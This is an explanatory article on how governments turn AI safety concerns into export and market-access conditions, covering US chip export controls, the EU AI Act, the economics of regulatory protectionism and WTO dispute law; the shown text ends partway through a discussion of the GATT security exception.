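# AI safety requirements as conditions of export and market access

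## How a safety rule becomes a condition of trade

Governments increasingly make trade in artificial intelligence depend on safety. A company that wants to ship the most advanced American AI chips to China needs permission from the US government. A company that wants to sell certain AI systems in the European Union must first show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's general AI law. Other governments examine foreign software for security risks, require companies to keep data inside the country, or write safety terms into their purchasing contracts. The stated aim is usually to prevent harm, such as military use by a rival state, espionage or a faulty medical decision. Companies subject to these conditions often say the real aim is to protect their competitors.

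Safety rules were conditions of trade long before AI. A government that decides which medicines or cars are safe enough for its citizens also decides, whether it means to or not, which foreign manufacturers can sell to them.

### From a worry to a permission

In the early 1990s, for example, British officials worried that substantial numbers of counterfeit and unsafe electrical plugs were reaching the market, and that people were buying appliances with no proper means of connecting them to the mains. *Electrical Equipment* (2007), a Department of Trade and Industry guide for suppliers, describes these concerns. In response, the UK Government's *Plugs and Sockets etc. (Safety) Regulations 1994* prohibit anyone from supplying an ordinary three-pin household plug unless it has the right fuse and a testing organisation has approved its type. To be approved, a type must normally meet BS 1363,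 a specification from the British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body.

The manufacturer then has to show that its plugs comply. A testing organisation, which the law calls a notified body, inspects or tests samples and has to satisfy itself that they conform and that the factory can be trusted to keep making plugs like them. If a sample fails the type test, the type fails, even where BS 1363 would allow a second try. Approval lasts at most seven years, and the holder has to report any change to the plug during that time. Once the plug is approved, the manufacturer may sell it. Importers bear the first responsibility for foreign equipment, so a factory abroad usually encounters the rule through its British customer.

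Trade lawyers' terms for the parts of this arrangement come from the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement), which limits how far the product rules of World Trade Organization (WTO) members may burden imports. A *technical regulation*, such as the 1994 Regulations, is a mandatory rule on a product's characteristics or on how it is made. A *standard*, such as BS 1363, is a published specification from a recognised body that is not mandatory by itself. *Conformity assessment* is any procedure for checking whether a product meets a technical regulation or standard, including sampling, testing, inspection and certification.

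A law can make a voluntary standard binding by referring to it. The 1994 Regulations did this with BS 1363 as it stood in July 1994. A committee of engineers wrote the standard, but later revisions became legally binding only once a minister had approved them.

An AI product can go through the same steps. Suppose a health ministry worries that software for reading chest X-rays misses disease more often in some patient groups than in others. It could issue a technical regulation capping the error rate for every group. A standards body could publish a method for measuring that rate. An independent laboratory could then run the software on images the developer has never seen, and hospitals could buy it if it passed. The EU AI Act works broadly like this for the systems it classes as high-risk.

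Each of those steps is harder for AI than for the plug. A plug's pins have a correct width. *Trading Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a book chapter on how AI enters the trading system, lists the problems testers face when they look for an equivalent for AI. They need human experts to judge the output, but leading experts disagree, or may be worse at the task than the machine. The system can draw sound inferences only within the range of its training data, and nobody can specify in advance how much data is enough. Testers can check whether it gives stable answers to a fixed set of inputs, but it will receive new ones in use. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also alter it overnight, whereas the holder of a plug approval reports an altered design to the notified body.

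Someone then has to choose the required level of trustworthiness. The first overview of trustworthiness in AI from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), published in May 2020, excludes that level from its scope, as the same chapter points out. Engineers can agree on how to count missed tumours, but how many are tolerable is a political decision, and two honest governments may decide it differently. Still, the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) reports broad agreement among governments, companies and civil society that technical regulations, standards and conformity assessment are central to making AI systems trustworthy.

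### What leaves a country and what enters it

The plug rule is a *market access requirement*, a condition that a foreign product or service must meet before anyone may sell it in the country. It protects people in that country. Governments also set conditions on what may leave. An *export licence* is government permission to send a controlled item abroad or pass it to a foreign person. Governments require one because someone elsewhere might use the item to cause harm. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants these licences.

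Export controls follow similar steps from risk to permission. From October 2024 BIS let certain foreign data centres qualify in advance to receive American AI chips. According to *Export License Exception Expanded*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a data centre that met strict conditions, including high standards of physical security and cybersecurity, joined a list of approved recipients. American exporters could then ship to it under one general authorisation instead of applying for a licence each time. This is much like type approval for a plug, except that the government vetted the customer rather than the product.

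Governments keep more discretion over export licensing than over market access. A plug that conforms gets approved, and a manufacturer who expects a refusal has 28 days to argue against it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, which gives exporters a chance of approval.

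A condition on imports burdens foreign sellers, often more than local ones, so it may shelter local industry. An export licence burdens the home country's own sellers first, but it can still protect other domestic firms by keeping scarce equipment at home and slowing down foreign rivals who need it. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) argues more generally that a country may hold back AI developers elsewhere by limiting access to funds, data or computing power.

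Among import controls, product approval is the most similar to the plug rule, and the EU AI Act is the main AI example. In a security review, officials examine a particular supplier or technology and may ban it. *Data localization* rules require companies to store or process data inside the country, so a foreign provider may have to build or rent servers there before it can serve anyone. Public purchasing terms apply only to what the government itself buys, so a company that refuses them can still sell to everyone else. On the export side, governments require licences for chips and, less consistently, control AI models. Trade agreements cover both imports and exports, since governments use them to promise one another what they will and will not demand.

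### Chips, weights and remote services

The law of trade in goods applies easily to a physical product such as a plug, but AI reaches foreign customers in at least three forms, and a different body of law governs each.

Chips are the easy case because they are goods, so customs officers can count them and the TBT Agreement covers technical regulations about them. Trade in them is also fairly free of tariffs. The Information Technology Agreement, which has 84 members by the WTO's count, abolishes duties on semiconductors and similar products and covers about 97 per cent of world trade in them. But technical barriers increasingly affect the goods that AI depends on, according to Shenglu Fashion's *2025 World Trade Report* (2025), a summary of that year's WTO flagship report.

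*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model, and they can be sent across a border as a download. Under a work programme dating from 1998, WTO members have argued about whether software delivered electronically is a good or a service, and the WTO describes the question as still open. It adds that members have not discussed AI models in that context. The question matters less under American export law, which controls "technology" as well as physical items. In January 2025 BIS created a control category for the weights of certain advanced models, but four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule that contained the category.

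The third form is a remote service. The customer rents computing power in a distant data centre or sends questions to a model on the provider's machines. The TBT Agreement excludes services, which are covered by the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). The central GATS obligations apply only in the sectors each member has chosen to list, where it must give foreign suppliers market access and treatment equal to that of local firms. The WTO found that 84 of 141 national lists include computer services and only 53 cover the whole sector. GATS also has little on standards and lacks the TBT Agreement's rules on technical requirements, so a government that regulates only AI-enabled services may never notify its trading partners.

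The trade duties that apply to a rule on the X-ray software depend on how the software is delivered. A manufacturer can build it into a scanner, a hospital can download it, or a clinic can send its images to a server abroad. If the ministry wrote the same accuracy rule for all three, it would owe foreign suppliers full TBT duties in the first case. Its duties in the second case are unsettled. In the third, they would depend on what it had promised on computer or health services years before anyone had such software in mind.

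Export controls have run into a similar problem. American rules limited the physical sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use the chips remotely, as McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. In November 2026 BIS moved to restrict this use, saying it aimed to bring the rules on remote access into line with those on physical shipment (BIS, 2026).

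BIS controls the rental of computing power through its rules on chips, rather than by licensing the service itself. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to ship the chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or in certain other countries. The duty can also fall on an operator who already has the chips and later starts renting them out to such customers on that scale. The same rule that tightened control over chips rented to Chinese companies also deleted the separate control category for model weights, which anyone holding the files could run.

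### Protection, and the charge of protection

Such rules always raise the suspicion that safety is a pretext. The WTO's *Technical barriers to trade* notes that regulations set arbitrarily "could be used as an excuse for protectionism." A rule that burdens foreign suppliers more than its stated aim requires, to the benefit of domestic ones, is usually called *regulatory protectionism*. Governments have plenty of temptation to write such rules for AI, because the expected profits are enormous and few outsiders can judge whether a technical requirement is necessary. Aaronson finds that nationalist AI policies appear to help the countries that already have the largest and most established technology firms.

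The opposite danger, that a legitimate safety rule will be struck down as a trade barrier, gets less attention. Countries often have honest reasons to regulate differently. The American National Standards Institute's *Standards Alliance Handbook 2022* (2022) gives the examples of a country prone to earthquakes, which may want stricter rules for building materials, and one with badly polluted air, which may want lower limits on car emissions. An exporter who would rather not redesign the product can call either rule a trade barrier, and in a literal sense it is one, because it raises the cost of selling there. But if that were enough to defeat a rule, Britain could not require fuses in its plugs.

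AI rules are especially open to this charge. Regulators are deciding with what *Trading Artificial Intelligence* calls "limited experience" and "highly imperfect information." A ministry that acts before the harm is well measured will have little evidence to show when a trading partner demands it, but if the ministry waits for better evidence, the harm may happen first.

Many safety measures also serve commercial interests. BS 1363 exists to protect people from electric shocks. BSI's *13A plugs, socket outlets, adaptors and connection units solution pack* also advertises it as a help in exporting to around 50 overseas markets that have adopted British specifications, which benefits manufacturers already making plugs to that design. The January 2026 chip rule, published in the Federal Register, combines the two purposes more openly. It makes a licence depend on the buyer screening its own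 customers, so that no unauthorised party gets remote access to the chips. It also requires assurance that the sale will not divert factory capacity from production for American users, and it caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the quantity sold for use in the United States.

A safety rule may pass because security officials and manufacturers want it for different reasons, and those reasons are a poor guide to its effects. A rule that officials wrote in good faith can still shut out foreign firms that pose no danger, and one that an industry lobbied for out of self-interest can still keep a dangerous product off the market. Aaronson describes AI policies that discriminate "with or without direct intent."

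The design of a measure is more informative. The main criteria are whether the government names a specific risk, whether it treats domestic and foreign suppliers alike where they pose the same risk, whether a less restrictive measure would be enough, and whether meeting the condition lifts the restriction. The plug rule meets these criteria well. The danger is clear, and a British factory needs the same approval as a foreign one. The UK Government also agreed to accept any standard recognised elsewhere in the European Economic Area that gave equal safety, and a plug that passes can go on sale.

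The chip conditions are more mixed. Customer screening addresses a named risk, and a careful buyer can do it, but buyers can do nothing to meet the condition on the supply of chips to Americans. The cap on chips to China is the oddest of the three. A cap could well serve security, but this one is tied to American sales, so if those double, the permitted quantity doubles too, although the chips are no less dangerous.

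## How a safety rule can favour domestic firms

The cap on chip exports to China openly favours American customers over Chinese ones, but most safety rules, like the plug rule, apply the same requirement to every supplier. Meeting that requirement can still cost a foreign company far more than a local one, even if no official intends it.

### Where the extra cost comes from

Suppose a country requires a certificate for software that reads chest X-rays, and the tests cost every applicant €1 million. A local company that sells 10,000 licences there pays €100 per licence for certification. A foreign company new to the market would sell 500, so it would pay €2,000 per licence. If it would make less than that on each licence before paying for the tests, it will stay out of the market, however good its software is.

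A fixed cost favours companies that already sell a lot in a market, wherever they are based. A domestic start-up with 500 customers would also pay €2,000 a licence, and a large foreign company with 10,000 would pay €100. The favoured companies are usually local, since most companies sell mainly at home, but in AI the established supplier is often American.

Exempting small firms from a safety rule can also discriminate against foreign ones. *Product Standards and Margins of Trade* (Fontagné, Orefice and colleagues, 2013) describes American refrigeration and labelling requirements for eggs that exempted producers with 3,000 hens or fewer. In 1998 the EU asked the United States to explain why it treated foreign and domestic eggs differently. A farm that ships eggs across the Atlantic probably has more than 3,000 hens, so the exemption would have helped small American farms and hardly any exporters.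 An AI law that exempted small developers would have much the same effect in a country where all the large developers were foreign.

The foreign X-ray company has probably paid for tests already. Suppose it sells 10,000 licences in its own country, where the tests also cost €1 million. If the importing country accepts the results, that €1 million is spread over 10,500 licences, or about €95 each, and the gap with the local company disappears. Requiring a second test brings the gap back, and adds no protection for patients if both tests check for the same faults.

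Accepting foreign results makes sense only if the foreign test would catch the faults that matter locally. Software that works well on one country's patients and scanners may do worse on another's. A ministry worried about this could accept the foreign laboratory's work on everything else and ask for one extra test on local images. If the extra test cost €100,000, it would add €200 to each of the foreign company's licences instead of €2,000.

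Some evidence suggests that testing matters this much. Fontagné and colleagues cite a survey of 619 firms in 17 developing countries, which found that testing procedures in foreign markets reduced the exported share of firms' sales by 19 per cent. *Let's Try Next Door* (Fontagné and Orefice, 2016) reviews studies of agreements between countries. One study found that trade rose strongly when countries accepted each other's tests, but not when they adopted a common standard. Another found that both increased trade among members, but that a common standard reduced exports from countries outside the agreement.

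A rule can also make firms pay for testing repeatedly. In 1997 the EU complained that Brazil wanted a certificate for each consignment of wine rather than for each type of wine. An AI certificate that lapsed with every update would have the same effect, and developers update their models often.

Another way to favour a local firm is to write the specification around something it already does. In 2005 the EU complained that the United States required foreign fruit and vegetable growers to use only American-made pesticides, some of which were illegal in Europe. American officials replied that the pesticides did not have to be American-made but had to be on the Environmental Protection Agency's list. Under either version of the rule, American growers could carry on as before, while some European growers had to change what they sprayed. In the X-ray case, a ministry could similarly test software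 only on images from the make of scanner that the local developer had used for training.

A rule that sets an accuracy target, rather than prescribing a design, lets foreign firms meet it in their own way. Adopting a specification that many countries share also helps them. According to research that Fontagné and colleagues cite, the most productive American electronics manufacturers became more likely to sell in Europe when the EU aligned its product standards with international ones.

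Some approval procedures require a company to hand over trade secrets. A tester who wants to know why X-ray software fails may ask for the training data, source code or model weights, which may be worth more to an AI developer than everything else it owns. The risk of a leak is greatest if a competitor owns the testing laboratory, or if the laboratory's staff expect to work for one. If a foreign company puts the chance of a leak at 2 per cent and the damage at €100 million, its expected loss is €2 million, twice the price of the tests. A local company submits the same files, but its expected loss may be smaller because it knows the laboratory better or would lose less from a leak.

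Disclosure duties can fall mainly on foreign firms when those firms make most of the products. The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to explain how they obtained, labelled and processed their data. Aaronson points out that this could look discriminatory, because most of the models concerned are American or Chinese, though she does not think the EU meant it to be. Testers can reduce the risk of a leak by examining a system's answers without taking a copy of the system, although they may then learn less about why it fails.

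Delay costs a seller money even when approval is certain. In 2005 the EU complained that American inspections of fruit and vegetables took so long that its exporters were suffering significant losses. Software loses value during a delay because it goes out of date. If a developer replaces its model every year, a six-month wait for approval halves the time it can sell each version. Delay favours local firms only if they wait less, perhaps because they saw the requirements in draft. Vague rules also cause delay. Aaronson reports that some foreign firms in China could not work out what the government meant by "important data", whose export it restricts.

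The X-ray rule may still be worth having, even though it gives the local company the whole market. Suppose that, without the tests, faulty software would do €5 million of harm in missed diagnoses, and that the tests prevent all of it. The foreign company leaves, and its 500 customers lose €400,000 between them because the local product suits them less well. Including the local company's €1 million for tests, the rule costs €1.4 million and prevents €5 million of harm. If the harm were only €1 million, the rule would cost more than it saved. If an equally good foreign test is available, accepting it also saves the €400,000, because the foreign company stays in the market.

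### European limits and African peanuts

A much-debated attempt to measure these effects concerns aflatoxins, poisons that certain fungi produce in crops such as peanuts and maize. Several can cause cancer. Before 2002, European countries set their own limits, which for aflatoxin B1, the most toxic, ranged from 1 to 25 parts per billion in edible peanuts. The EU then set a common limit of 2. The international food standard, the Codex Alimentarius, allows roughly 10.

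Shortly before the change, Otsuki, Sewadeh and Wilson (2001), in *A Race to the Top?*, forecast its effect on African exporters. They used data on trade between nine African and 15 European countries from 1989 to 1998. With a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their economic size and the distance between them, they estimated how much less the countries with stricter standards bought. They concluded that the new standard would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts by 64 per cent, or $670 million, compared with the international standard. It would prevent about 1.4 deaths per billion people a year, which is less than one death a year in the EU, which then had fewer than 400 million inhabitants.

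On those figures the limit was very hard to justify. Several years after it took effect, Xiong and Beghin (2010), in *Aflatoxin Redux*, checked what had happened to exports of groundnuts (peanuts). They found two weaknesses in the earlier team's work on the same crop. That team had only one survey of national limits, so it had to assume that each country's limit never changed. It therefore couldn't tell whether a strict country bought few African groundnuts because of its limit or because of some other lasting feature, such as a dislike of peanuts. The team had also left out every case in which two countries traded nothing. Such cases made up 88 per cent of Xiong and Beghin's records for edible groundnuts, and they are needed to show whether a limit stops trade from starting.

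Xiong and Beghin extended the data to 2006 to compare trade before and after the change, and kept the observations of zero trade. They found no significant effect of the limit on African exports with any of several statistical methods. African supply mattered much more. They offer two explanations. Problems on the farm or in transport may have held exports back before the limit could. In several cases inspectors had found African produce so contaminated that it failed the international standard too, so a looser European limit would not have helped its growers. Alternatively, the limit may have raised exporters' costs but also led European shoppers to trust the nuts and buy more.

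This does not prove the limit was harmless. An effect is hard to detect when so few countries trade at all, and Xiong and Beghin had to assume that national limits stayed the same until 2002. They did not examine cereals or dried fruit, which the $670 million forecast included. Still, the steep fall that the earlier team predicted for groundnuts did not appear.

Differences between national rules might matter more than how strict they are. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) cites an estimate that a single aflatoxin standard, based on the international one, would have raised trade in cereals and nuts among 46 countries by more than $6 billion, or over 50 per cent, compared with trade under the 1998 rules. Two of the three researchers who made the 2001 forecast also produced this estimate, again before the European change, so it calls for similar caution.

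### French exporters and falling tariffs

Researchers need company-level records to find out which firms bear the cost of a rule. Fontagné and colleagues matched French customs data for 1995 to 2005 with 80 *specific trade concerns* that the EU had raised about other countries' rules on food safety and animal and plant health. A specific trade concern is a complaint that one WTO member makes in committee about another's product rule, short of a lawsuit.

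French firms were about 2 percentage points less likely to export a product to a country whose rule was the subject of a complaint. Where the median firm did export, its sales were about 22 per cent lower. Large exporters lost much less than small ones, as one would expect from the X-ray example. Firms that kept exporting charged higher prices, either because they had improved their products or because they had fewer competitors.

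Fontagné and Orefice made a similar comparison for technical rules, which cover goods of all kinds. Some exporters left the market. Here, firms that sold in many countries were especially likely to leave, because they could send their goods elsewhere. These are often the most productive firms, so the importing country lost some of its best suppliers. The average firm that stayed sold no less than before. A cost on every unit would have reduced its sales, so Fontagné and Orefice conclude that the burden was mainly a fixed cost, the kind that creates the €1,900 gap. Their finding suggests that a large AI developer might skip a small country with an expensive certificate, even though it could afford the fee.

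Both studies cover only rules that a government complained about. This is deliberate, because many product rules do not restrict trade and some increase it, but it means the results apply to unusually burdensome rules. WTO members notified more than 13,000 technical measures between 1995 and 2009, and raised only 318 concerns about such measures between 1995 and 2011.

If governments use product rules to protect local industry, new rules should appear where tariffs have recently fallen. Beverelli, Boffa and Keck (2014), in *Trade Policy Substitution*, tested this with WTO complaints from 1996 to 2011. They counted only complaints about new rules, so that the tariff cut would normally have come first, and compared each country and product group with itself over time. In OECD countries, which are mostly rich, a tariff cut raised the probability of a complaint about a technical rule by 0.7 to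 1.4 per cent, depending on the size of the cut. In other countries the probability fell by 2.3 to 3.7 per cent. The probability of a complaint about food, animal and plant health rules rose in both groups, by 1.6 to 2.3 per cent.

Beverelli and colleagues argue that local producers want a stricter rule when they can meet it more cheaply than their foreign competitors, which happens more often in rich countries. When a tariff stops protecting these producers, such a rule can partly replace it, even though they also have to pay to comply. Stricter rules could also follow tariff cuts without any protectionist motive, because lower tariffs bring in more unfamiliar products, some of them unsafe, and consumers ask for more regulation. Beverelli and colleagues say that their data do not let them separate the two explanations.

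The other studies have the same difficulty with intent. A complaint records what an exporting country thought of a rule, and customs data record what firms shipped, but neither shows why officials wrote the rule. The French records also contain nothing about the exporters' local competitors, so they cannot show whether those firms gained. Nor can they show whether fewer people fell ill. In customs data, a rule that reduces trade by keeping out contaminated food may look exactly like a rule that a local industry asked for.

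### AI nationalism

For AI, Aaronson relies on case studies rather than trade statistics. She uses "AI nationalism" for policies that other scholars usually discuss as AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to understand, develop and regulate AI systems for itself. She argues that such policies help the countries with the largest technology firms, partly because of fixed costs. If a government makes companies keep data inside the country, Amazon, Google and Microsoft can spread the expense more easily than a smaller cloud provider can.

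Public money adds to the advantage. The EU lets European companies and researchers use its AI supercomputers, an American programme gives researchers in the United States computing power, and 17 Chinese cities have promised AI start-ups vouchers for computing time. Most other governments cannot match this spending. Few firms can compete at the top level in any case. According to a 2023 paper by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, only about 20 firms had the computing power, capital and data needed to develop large language models (cited by Aaronson).

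A small country might impose a costly AI certificate to help its start-ups, and find that only American companies could afford it. The usual idea of protection, in which a country shelters its own firms, therefore does not quite fit the AI market. The Dutch government already worries that relying on American firms for data, computing power and AI development could make it strategically dependent.

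Aaronson's evidence has limits. She calls her cases "selective, descriptive and incomplete" and says most countries have not adopted such policies. Those that have are mostly rich and were already strong in AI, so it is hard to tell how much the policies helped them. Many of her examples are subsidies or export controls rather than safety rules, and she says the supercomputer programmes may distort trade but were not designed to do so.

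There is also a good case that a safety rule can burden foreign firms more without being protectionist. An effective rule burdens whoever sells unsafe products, so foreign firms will be burdened more if their products fail more often. Rules can also help careful foreign firms. A hospital cannot judge X-ray software by looking at it, so it may prefer a supplier it knows, often a local one. A trusted certificate lets an unknown foreign company show that its product works.

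Disdier, Gaigné and Herghelegiu (2017), in *Trade Margins, Price, and Product Quality Adjustments to Non-Tariff Measures*, modelled markets of this sort, where buyers cannot easily judge quality. In their model, a minimum standard drives out unproductive firms that make poor products, as intended. It also drives out some firms with good products, because customers move to the most productive sellers.

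The burden of a rule can also change over time. The Food Security Portal, a website on food policy, notes that stricter food standards can be too expensive for small farmers, but can push producers towards better methods and higher incomes in the long run. Firms that might gain from a costly rule do not always want it. Aaronson observes that giant technology firms often lobby against regulation, even though a heavy fixed cost would hurt their smaller rivals more.

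A government's response to a cheaper alternative is better evidence of protectionism than the size of the burden a safety rule imposes. A €1 million test for X-ray software is not a sign of protectionism on its own. It would be one if a foreign laboratory had already tested the software on the same images with the same pass mark, and the ministry insisted on a second test but could not name a fault that the second test might find.

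## What trade law allows, and how past disputes were decided

If a ministry insists on a second test for X-ray software and cannot name a fault that the test might find, the developer's government, but not the developer itself, can challenge the rule at the WTO. The two governments first hold talks, which the WTO calls consultations. If those fail, the complaining government can ask for a panel, usually three specialists, who hear both sides and publish a ruling. The loser can appeal to the Appellate Body, but all seven of its seats are empty and it has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. Its earlier rulings are still the main guide to the law.

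Complaints about imports usually rest on the TBT Agreement or on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), an older and broader treaty on trade in goods. Complaints about exports rest mainly on GATT. The choice of treaty affects who has to prove what. Under the TBT Agreement, a government that calls a rule unnecessary has to show that a better one was available. Under GATT, the complaining government only has to show that the rule discriminates or restricts trade, and the defending government must then prove that an exception covers it.

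### The tests for product rules

Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement requires a technical regulation to treat imports no less favourably than like products made at home or in other countries. In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with a distinctive flavour other than tobacco or menthol, to discourage young people from starting to smoke. Nearly all the clove cigarettes that Americans smoked came from Indonesia, so the ban ended that trade. Menthol cigarettes had about a quarter of the market and came almost entirely from American factories. Indonesia complained, and the Appellate Body decided the case, *US–Clove Cigarettes*, in 2012.

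The judges found that clove and menthol cigarettes were like products because they competed for the same smokers and both flavours hide the harshness of tobacco. The American ban on clove cigarettes had also clearly put the Indonesian product at a competitive disadvantage. This alone was not a breach, since a rule may disadvantage imports if the whole disadvantage comes from a legitimate distinction between products. The American government argued that banning menthol too would send millions of addicted smokers into withdrawal, strain the health system and feed a black market. The Appellate Body was not persuaded, because those smokers were addicted to nicotine and could still get it from ordinary cigarettes.

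The United States lost because its ban on flavoured cigarettes exempted menthol. The panel had rejected Indonesia's separate claim that the ban itself was unnecessary, and Indonesia did not appeal on that point. The United States could therefore have complied by banning menthol too, but it kept the exemption, and the two governments settled in 2014. A ministry that exempted X-ray software already installed in its hospitals, most of it local, would face the same difficulty, because it would have to explain why the installed software was less likely to miss a tumour.

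Article 2.2 forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than is necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective. It lists national security, health, safety, environmental protection and the prevention of deceptive practices as legitimate objectives, but others can qualify. A panel weighs how much the rule restricts trade, how much it contributes to its objective and how serious the consequences would be if the objective were not met. It then usually compares the rule with alternatives the complainant proposes. An alternative shows that the rule is too restrictive only if it restricts trade less, contributes as much to the objective and is reasonably available to the government.

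Australia's plain packaging law met that test when Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia challenged it. Since December 2012, the law has required all cigarette packs to be the same drab brown, with the brand name in a standard typeface and no logo. The complainants argued that Australia could instead raise the minimum age for buying tobacco, raise tobacco taxes, run better anti-smoking campaigns or vet each pack design. The panel rejected all four alternatives in 2018. Plain packs restricted trade mainly by reducing smoking, and the complainants had not shown that a tax or an age limit that reduced smoking as much would restrict trade less. The Appellate Body faulted part of the panel's reasoning but upheld the result in June 2020, in the last report it issued.

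Australia was the first country to require plain tobacco packaging, so it had no results from other countries and relied on studies of how people react to packaging. The complainants attacked the methods of those studies, but the panel accepted the studies as credible evidence from respected sources. This gives some support to AI regulators who act on early evidence. They need serious research behind a rule, but not proof that it has already worked elsewhere.

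Article 2.4 also requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for their purpose. In *EC–Sardines*, decided in 2002, Peru challenged a European rule that reserved the name "sardines" on preserved fish for *Sardina pilchardus*, a species found mainly off Europe and North Africa. Peruvian canners use a related Pacific fish, and the Codex Alimentarius, a set of international food standards, allowed them to call it sardines if they added a country or species name.

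The EU replied that European shoppers understood "sardines" to mean only the European species. The Appellate Body required Peru to prove that the international standard would achieve the EU's aims, and found that Peru had done so, because a label such as "Peruvian sardines" would tell shoppers what was in the can. The panel had also noted that the European rule might itself have taught shoppers to expect only one species. It warned that if a government could rely on expectations it had created, its trade barrier would be "self-justifying". The EU changed its rule in 2003.

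Panels presume that a rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it serves one of the purposes listed in Article 2.2 and follows an international standard. Australia relied on this presumption to defend its plain packaging of tobacco, citing guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, but the panel did not accept that the guidelines were a standard.

The protection that trade law gives to rules based on international standards is uncertain for AI. The TBT Agreement does not list recognised standards bodies, but in a 2012 dispute over dolphin-safe tuna labels, the Appellate Body held that a body must be open to all WTO members on equal terms to qualify. Several organisations are writing AI standards, so governments could argue over which ones qualify. ISO's overview of AI trustworthiness sets no required level, so a ministry could follow an ISO method for counting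 the tumours an AI system misses and still have to defend its own pass mark.

Article 5 covers conformity assessment and limits several burdens on foreign firms. Procedures must not be stricter than necessary to give adequate confidence that a product complies. Officials must work as quickly as possible, ask only for the information they need, and protect a foreign applicant's secrets as they would a local one's. Article 6 adds that a government should accept foreign test results whenever it can, if it trusts the foreign procedure to give equal assurance. The second test for X-ray software would be hardest to defend here.

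Panels have rarely ruled on Article 5. One did so in a dispute over the EU's ban on seal products, which took effect in 2010. The ban had exceptions, and anyone relying on one needed a certificate from a recognised body. No such body was ready on the day the ban began, so even seal products that qualified could not enter. The panel found that this broke Article 5. The Appellate Body later set the finding aside because it concluded that the ban was not a technical regulation. Even so, any government that requires AI certificates before a laboratory can issue them will shut out suppliers whose products comply.

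### Ethical grounds and the general exceptions

Canada and Norway brought the seal case because their hunters lost the European market while Greenland's largely kept it. The EU allowed products from traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities, a category that covered nearly all of Greenland's catch and hardly any of Canada's or Norway's. It also allowed products from small hunts intended to manage fish stocks. GATT forbids favouring one foreign country's goods over another's, or domestic goods over foreign ones. The EU had to defend itself under Article XX, the treaty's general exceptions.

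Under Article XX, a government must first show that its measure serves a listed purpose, such as protecting public morals, protecting human, animal or plant life or health, or conserving natural resources. For morals and health, the measure must also be "necessary", which involves much the same comparison with alternatives as Article 2.2. The government must then show that it applies the measure without "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" and that the measure is not a disguised restriction on trade.

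In *EC–Seal Products* (2014), the EU's ban on seal products passed the first stage. The Appellate Body accepted that EU citizens' objections to the suffering of hunted seals were a matter of public morals. Canada and Norway had suggested allowing imports from hunts that inspectors certified as humane. The judges agreed with the panel that this was not a real alternative, partly because it is difficult to monitor hunters in the conditions of a seal hunt.

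The EU failed at the second stage. Indigenous hunts could cause the same suffering as commercial ones, and the EU had done little to reduce it. The criteria for the indigenous exception were so vague that an essentially commercial hunt could qualify. The EU had also done less to help Canadian Inuit use the exception than to help Greenlanders. In 2015 it kept the ban, linked the indigenous exception to animal welfare and dropped the exception for fisheries management.

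A government that banned software for guessing workers' emotions could probably use the same defence, even without evidence of physical harm. The seal ruling gives governments wide freedom to decide what offends their citizens' values, but much less freedom to allow equally offensive products from suppliers they favour.

### Limits on exports

Export controls start from a worse position, because Article XI of GATT forbids members to restrict exports by any means other than duties, taxes or other charges, and it expressly covers export licences. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) examines how this applies to the American chip controls. In 1988 a panel ruled against Japan over delays of up to three months in licensing semiconductor exports. A later panel, in a case about Indian import licences, held that any licence that officials are free to refuse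 is a restriction. Another, in a case about Chinese raw materials, objected that officials could demand an unspecified number of "other" documents. It accepted, however, that a government may use licences to apply a restriction that another article permits, provided that the licence adds no further restriction.

The United States could argue that "export licences" in Article XI means only licences for sharing out a quota. Jaffe finds some support for this in the pattern of past complaints, but WTO guidance is evidence against it. Under that guidance, governments should notify every such restriction, including those imposed for security reasons, and name the exception that justifies it. No panel has decided whether a security-based export control breaks Article XI.

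The main test of another justification, conservation, was *China–Rare Earths*. China produced more than nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and limited exports with quotas and duties. The United States, the EU and Japan complained in 2012. China argued that the quotas were for conservation, which Article XX permits if the government also restricts production or consumption at home.

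China did limit mining, but the panel found that the export quotas served its industrial policy by reserving supplies for Chinese manufacturers. The quotas could also have encouraged Chinese factories to use more of the metals by making them easier to get at home. The Appellate Body upheld the ruling in August 2014. China also argued that the duties reduced pollution from mining, but the panel found them unnecessary for that because China could limit or tax the mining itself. China ended the quotas and duties in 2015.

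Like those quotas, the American condition that chip sales to China must not divert factory capacity from American users secures supply for buyers at home. The United States could not defend it as conservation, because chips are not a natural resource. Article XI allows temporary limits to relieve a critical shortage of an essential product, but if no such shortage existed, the United States would have to rely on the national security exception.

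### The security exception

Article XXI allows a WTO member, in certain circumstances, to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Two of those circumstances could cover AI chips. One is trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. The other is "war or other emergency in international relations". The wording leaves open how far anyone else may question a government that invokes the clause.

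For 70 years governments mostly avoided the question. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that the United States was licensing exports to eastern Europe more strictly than exports elsewhere. Czechoslovakia warned that if goods counted as military whenever they added to a country's "war potential", almost anything would qualify. GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 and, as Jaffe recounts, never examined whether the licences broke GATT's ordinary rules.

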